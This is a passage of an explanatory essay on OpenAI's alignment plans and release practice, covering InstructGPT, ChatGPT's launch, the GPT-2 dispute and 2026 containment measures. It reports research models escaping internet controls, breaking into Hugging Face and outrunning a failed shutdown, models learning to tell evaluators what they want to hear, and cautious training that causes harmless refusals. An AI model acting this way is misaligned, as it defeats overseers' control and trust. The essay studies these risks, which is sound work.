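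OpenAI acknowledged that a model that follows instructions better may be easier to misuse. It wanted to train models to refuse some requests, but described doing this reliably as an open research problem. One difficulty is that a model might also learn to refuse harmless requests. At least until its models could refuse, InstructGPT made OpenAI's control over access more important, and the company planned to keep reviewing applications, filtering content and monitoring use.

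### Whose preferences?

OpenAI aligned InstructGPT with the preferences of a small group of labellers, who worked through Upwork and Scale AI and were chosen partly for their ability to spot sensitive content. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. Two labellers agreed about which answer was better roughly 73% of the time, but to save money OpenAI usually had only one person judge each comparison.

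Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had probably not just learned the quirks of the labellers who trained it. However, both groups came from the same two companies.

OpenAI's researchers also shaped the results, because they wrote the labellers' instructions. During training, they told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final tests, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers said was what they really cared about. The training instructions probably explain some of InstructGPT's willingness to carry out harmful requests. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that labellers, researchers or customers were the right people to decide how a model should behave.

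### Which method did customers get?

OpenAI sold different models from the ones in the paper. In a footnote to the January post, it wrote that its API models used the same human feedback but a "similar but slightly different training method", which it would describe later. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) gives the details. OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and its successor text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning, on answers written by people and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. It used reinforcement learning with a reward model only for text-davinci-003, which came out in November 2022.

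The difference is more than slight, because the two earlier models were trained without reinforcement learning, the "RL" in RLHF. But the highly rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, according to Jan Leike, who helped lead the InstructGPT project. Some effects of RLHF may have reached customers that way.

In a forum post titled *openai lied about sft vs rlhf*, a critic accused OpenAI of deceiving its readers. One commenter replied that the company had told no explicit lie, but that its documentation was easy to misread and it did little to correct the mistake. That seems fair to the January post, which disclosed that there was a difference. OpenAI's August 2022 description of RLHF as "our main technique for aligning our deployed language models today" is harder to defend. The best text model on the API was then text-davinci-002. Its popularity with customers was evidence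 that human feedback made models more useful, but not that reinforcement learning did.

### A plan for stronger systems

That sentence comes from *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), in which Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out how OpenAI hoped to align AGI. They did not expect RLHF to be enough. RLHF depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, which gets harder as models do work such as writing a large program or a scientific paper. If people can't find the flaws, training rewards whatever looks right to them, and models may learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear.

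OpenAI planned to keep training models with human feedback, to train models to help people evaluate other models, and eventually to build models that do alignment research themselves. It knew of no solution that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought one would be very hard to find. Its more modest aim was to build a system aligned well enough to make faster and better progress on the problem than people could. Human researchers would then spend more and more of their time reviewing the system's work.

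OpenAI had already tried the second part in a few experiments. One model wrote chapter summaries to help people judge the summary of a whole book, and another browsed the web and provided quotations and links to help people check the accuracy of its answers. The most thorough experiment tested a model that criticised summaries.

In that experiment, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), participants read a long passage, a question about it and a summary that answered the question. They had to list as many flaws in the summary as they could. Half worked alone, and the others also saw eight criticisms written by a model, which they could use, edit or ignore. The model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the rest, either doing their best or planting a flaw that was hard to detect.

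People with assistance found about 50% more flaws. To check whether the extra criticisms were valid, the researchers asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to judge them. They judged 71% of the criticisms from assisted participants valid, compared with 73% from those working alone. Assisted participants found the planted flaw 45% of the time, and those working alone found it 27% of the time. The assistance therefore helped, though most of the additional flaws were minor and assisted participants still missed the planted flaw more than half the time.

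Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could explain the flaw to a person. Larger models improved at both, but the researchers found no clear sign that the gap between the two was closing. A model could apparently have relevant knowledge about a bad answer that it did not put into words, which is a problem for a plan in which people depend on models to point out mistakes. The researchers had trained the critic only to imitate human criticisms, and did not know whether their results would hold for models trained by reinforcement learning.

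### What the plan assumed

OpenAI's plan depended on the assumption that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it. Leike defended this assumption in an essay that December, arguing that evaluation is easier in many other activities too. For example, comparing two smartphones is far easier than building a better one. Critics doubted that this holds for alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, had argued in June that people would be unable to check any AI output powerful enough to make the world safe. A flaw in an alignment method might also appear only once a system is too capable to correct, whereas a buyer can try a phone and return it.

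AI assistance is meant to reduce this difficulty, but OpenAI acknowledged that it could amplify subtle biases or weaknesses in the assistant. The critique experiment supports the modest claim that assistance helps people check short texts. The researchers knew where the planted flaws were, but nobody would know in advance where the flaws in new alignment research are.

The plan also depended on models becoming useful researchers before they became dangerous. OpenAI argued that a research assistant needs human-level ability only in the relevant fields, which should make it easier to align than a system much smarter than people at everything. But OpenAI conceded in its list of limitations that even the least capable model that could help might already be too dangerous if poorly aligned.

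Readers also raised the problem of inner alignment, in which a model behaves well in training but has learned a different goal from the one its trainers intended. One OpenAI employee referred them to an essay by Leike but was unsure that the approach would work in the worst case. Another commenter suggested that early assistants might not need a full solution, because people could use them to look for one while the assistants were still too weak to do much harm. This works only if developers can tell when that period is ending. For that reason, another critic objected to relying on informal intuitions about safety when running ever more capable systems. The reply was that a model like GPT-3 was plainly not dangerous enough to justify great caution, but that stronger models would be.

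OpenAI also found it reassuring that language models "out of the box" were not independent agents and did not pursue their own goals, and that they could do alignment research without unrestricted internet access. This was a fair description of a model that only continues text. But developers could give such a model tools and train it to complete long tasks, and WebGPT, one of the systems OpenAI named as a foundation for its research assistants, already browsed the web.

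OpenAI also said it was investing too little in robustness and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It warned that lessons from InstructGPT might not carry over if AI advanced in sudden jumps, and that the hardest part of alignment might have little to do with training signals. These concessions are large enough that the plan looks more like uncertain research than a guarantee of safety.

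In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to carry out the plan. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and set a goal of solving the alignment problem within four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to products.

By late 2026 language models routinely work as agents, so OpenAI can no longer take comfort in their passivity, as it did in 2022. Its hope that AI could do research has held up better. Models do a growing share of AI research, and they became useful for it before methods of aligning them were reliable. The plan now depends most on people's ability to check the models' work, which is the assumption with the least evidence behind it.

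## What did OpenAI announce with ChatGPT, and did the launch fit its practice of gradual release?

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, a language model that people could talk to on a web page. OpenAI called the release a "research preview" and said it wanted users' feedback on the model's strengths and weaknesses. ChatGPT was free during the preview, and anyone could sign up, as Fortune reported.

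### From instructions to conversation

OpenAI made ChatGPT by fine-tuning a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which succeeded GPT-3. That model had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT and trained it by the same method, RLHF.

The new element was training on conversations. OpenAI's trainers wrote whole dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these dialogues with InstructGPT's training data, which it converted into dialogue form. To collect rankings, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random and generated several alternatives for trainers to rank. Because each ranked message was part of a longer exchange, the model could learn to take earlier messages into account.

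OpenAI illustrated the improvement with a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. InstructGPT replied that Columbus had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT replied that he had died in 1506, then described what he would have thought of the visit.

### Why false answers were hard to fix

OpenAI listed five limitations:

- ChatGPT sometimes gave answers that sounded plausible but were wrong or made no sense.
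- It might fail to answer a question and then answer it correctly after a slight rewording.
- It was often wordy and overused certain phrases, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.
- It usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant, when ideally it would have asked.
- It sometimes followed harmful instructions or showed bias.

OpenAI said the first of these was hard to fix, partly because reinforcement learning had no "source of truth". If the people ranking two answers missed an error, nothing else in the process corrected it. Training the model to be more cautious also made it decline questions it could have answered correctly.

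The third reason is that trainers write example answers based on what they know themselves, but the best answer for the model to imitate depends on what the model has learned. Suppose a trainer correctly names the birthplace of an obscure poet. If the model never learned that fact, the example teaches it to name a birthplace whether or not it has learned one. If the trainer writes "I don't know" when the model has learned the fact, the example teaches it to hold back. The trainer can't easily tell whether the model has learned the fact.

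User feedback could help only partly, because people are least likely to report a false answer when it sounds right.

### The safeguards

OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse inappropriate requests. It also used its Moderation API, an automatic filter, to warn about or block some kinds of unsafe content. It expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and flag some harmless text. Users could report bad answers and filter errors through the ChatGPT page. OpenAI also ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits, an idea it took partly from the bounties software companies pay for reports of security flaws. It especially wanted to hear about harmful answers that came up when nobody was trying to provoke them, and about risks it did not yet know of.

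OpenAI called the launch "the latest step in OpenAI's iterative deployment of increasingly safe and useful AI systems". It said lessons from GPT-3 and Codex had shaped the safeguards, and that RLHF had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful outputs. OpenAI gave no figures for ChatGPT, and InstructGPT's mixed results on invented facts and toxicity only partly support the claim about RLHF.

### How the launch differed from earlier ones

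| Launch | Who could use it at first | Waiting list or trial group | Check on uses beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 API, June 2020 | A limited group of testers | Yes | OpenAI reviewed applications before they went live |
| Codex, August 2021 | Developers admitted to a private beta | Yes | OpenAI planned reviews like those for GPT-3 |
| DALL·E 2, April 2022 | Artists, researchers and other trusted users | Yes | OpenAI chose the users |
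| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Anyone who signed up | No | None announced |

OpenAI opened the GPT-3 API to everyone after about 17 months and DALL·E 2 after more than five months, but it opened ChatGPT to everyone at launch. It skipped the step of starting with a small group of users, which it had listed in March 2022 among its main safety practices.

It is harder to judge whether the missing review departed from OpenAI's practice. OpenAI's reviews covered products that other companies built on its models, and ChatGPT was its own product. But ChatGPT was the kind of open-ended application that OpenAI had treated as riskier in 2020.

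The launch fit iterative deployment because OpenAI drew on lessons from earlier systems, but it was not a staged release, since everyone got access at once.

### What insiders said later

A year after the launch, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise OpenAI had launched ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2023). Their article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press. One employee told them that colleagues had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president tweeted that ChatGPT had reached a million users within five days.

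The detail about safety staff is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it concerns people who were not working on the launch, and others may have checked the model. The bets are more informative because they suggest that staff expected something close to a large trial. OpenAI could have made the launch a large trial by capping sign-ups at 100,000. It had also limited the number of new DALL·E 2 users that May.

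Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, said the board had no advance notice either. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she told a podcast in May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). She accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years and sometimes lying to it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*, she also said he had often given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, which made it basically impossible for the board to know how well those processes worked.

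OpenAI referred reporters to a statement by Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board. Taylor said he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". According to PYMNTS, he added that an independent review of Altman's brief removal in 2023 had found that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety. That finding does not settle whether Altman told the board about ChatGPT beforehand. Toner's account matters because the board was supposed to control the company on behalf of its non-profit mission.

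### The case for the launch

The best argument for the open launch is that it made little new technology available. Developers could already sign up for OpenAI's API without a waiting list, so a spammer could get a capable language model without ChatGPT. VentureBeat noted that text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model trained with RLHF, came out at about the same time.

OpenAI also had reason to want a large and varied group of users. In March 2022 it had reported that people often misused GPT-3 in ways it had not predicted, and a small group of trusted users might never have tried those misuses. Because OpenAI kept the model's weights private, it could still change ChatGPT or shut it down.

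These arguments are more convincing about deliberate misuse than about false answers. Unlike the API, which was for developers, ChatGPT was free and needed no programming, so it reached many people who might not know how often such a model was wrong. A small trial could have measured how often users believed its mistakes. ChatGPT had a million users in five days, so OpenAI had to learn about such problems while they were already affecting many people.

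### The dispute over GPT-2

In 2025 OpenAI defended releasing systems early in broader terms in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden leap, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, today's systems would be useful mainly as practice for that moment, and it would make sense to treat them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI said it had taken this approach with GPT-2.

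OpenAI had since come to expect a series of steadily more useful systems. In that case, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI called ChatGPT's release a Rorschach test, in which people see different things in the same inkblot. People who expected a sudden leap in AI thought the release harmed AGI safety, while those who expected gradual progress thought it was a chance to learn.

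Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who was closely involved in discussions about releasing GPT-2, accused the company of rewriting the history of that release. Nolan (2025) quoted his reply in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Brundage argued that GPT-2's release was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He said none of this depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He worried more that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof, so that people would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to justify holding a model back.

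The record from 2019 supports Brundage on OpenAI's motives, because the misuse that the company said it feared was misuse of GPT-2 itself.

OpenAI has a better case that the danger turned out to be small, since it found no strong evidence of misuse. But it could not have known that in February 2019, so its caution may still have been reasonable.

The disagreement matters because it affects what a developer should do before it has evidence of whether a model is harmful. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model while it looked for harm, but it opened ChatGPT to everyone and planned to fix problems as they appeared. If its caution over GPT-2 came from a mistaken theory about AGI, OpenAI had little reason to repeat that caution. But if GPT-2 was an early case of iterative deployment, as Brundage argued, OpenAI later dropped one of the method's main precautions.

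OpenAI's argument also assumes that lessons from one system will apply to the next. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. He was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, warned that gradual rollouts could still expose the public to harmful behaviour before developers fixed it.

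If progress is gradual, that is a reason to release systems regularly, but it does not settle how many people should get each one on the first day. OpenAI was able to learn from DALL·E 2's users when there were only a few thousand of them. In the 2025 post, OpenAI accepted that it might limit some future models to trusted users if the models' risks became unacceptable.

### Risks before release

By 2026 OpenAI also had to deal with harm from models it had not released. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, its models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no plans to release the research model mainly responsible, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety measures.

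On 20 September another research model gained limited internet access during training. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for more than two hours until someone stopped it by hand (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Campbell reported that the company would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training (*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

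OpenAI set out its current practice on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff and release to customers. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm at that stage. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. Staff then use the model in their daily work, where it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. After release, OpenAI also investigates users who may be misusing the model.

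Learning from public release can't deal with risks at the first two stages. Users can report faults only once they have the model, and a model that was going to break out during training would have done so by then. They can never report faults in a research model that OpenAI doesn't release. Lessons from an earlier release may help, but only if the new model behaves similarly under similar conditions.

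日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI gave three reasons why the conditions differ. Models in research have not finished the safety training and checks that OpenAI requires before release. Researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than customers do, and in one case had 10,000 agents work together on a famous mathematics problem. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

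OpenAI has also tried to apply iterative deployment inside the company. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave a few staff access to a model that could work alone for long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the safeguards and then restored limited access. This is closer to the releases of GPT-2 and DALL·E 2 than to that of ChatGPT, because OpenAI found the problems while few people were using the model. But internal deployment still begins only after training has produced a model that staff can use.

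Before that, OpenAI has to rely on safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for managing severe risks, requires these safeguards for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. In August 2026 OpenAI reported early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach that level in cybersecurity. By then it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

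In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was still working towards that standard.
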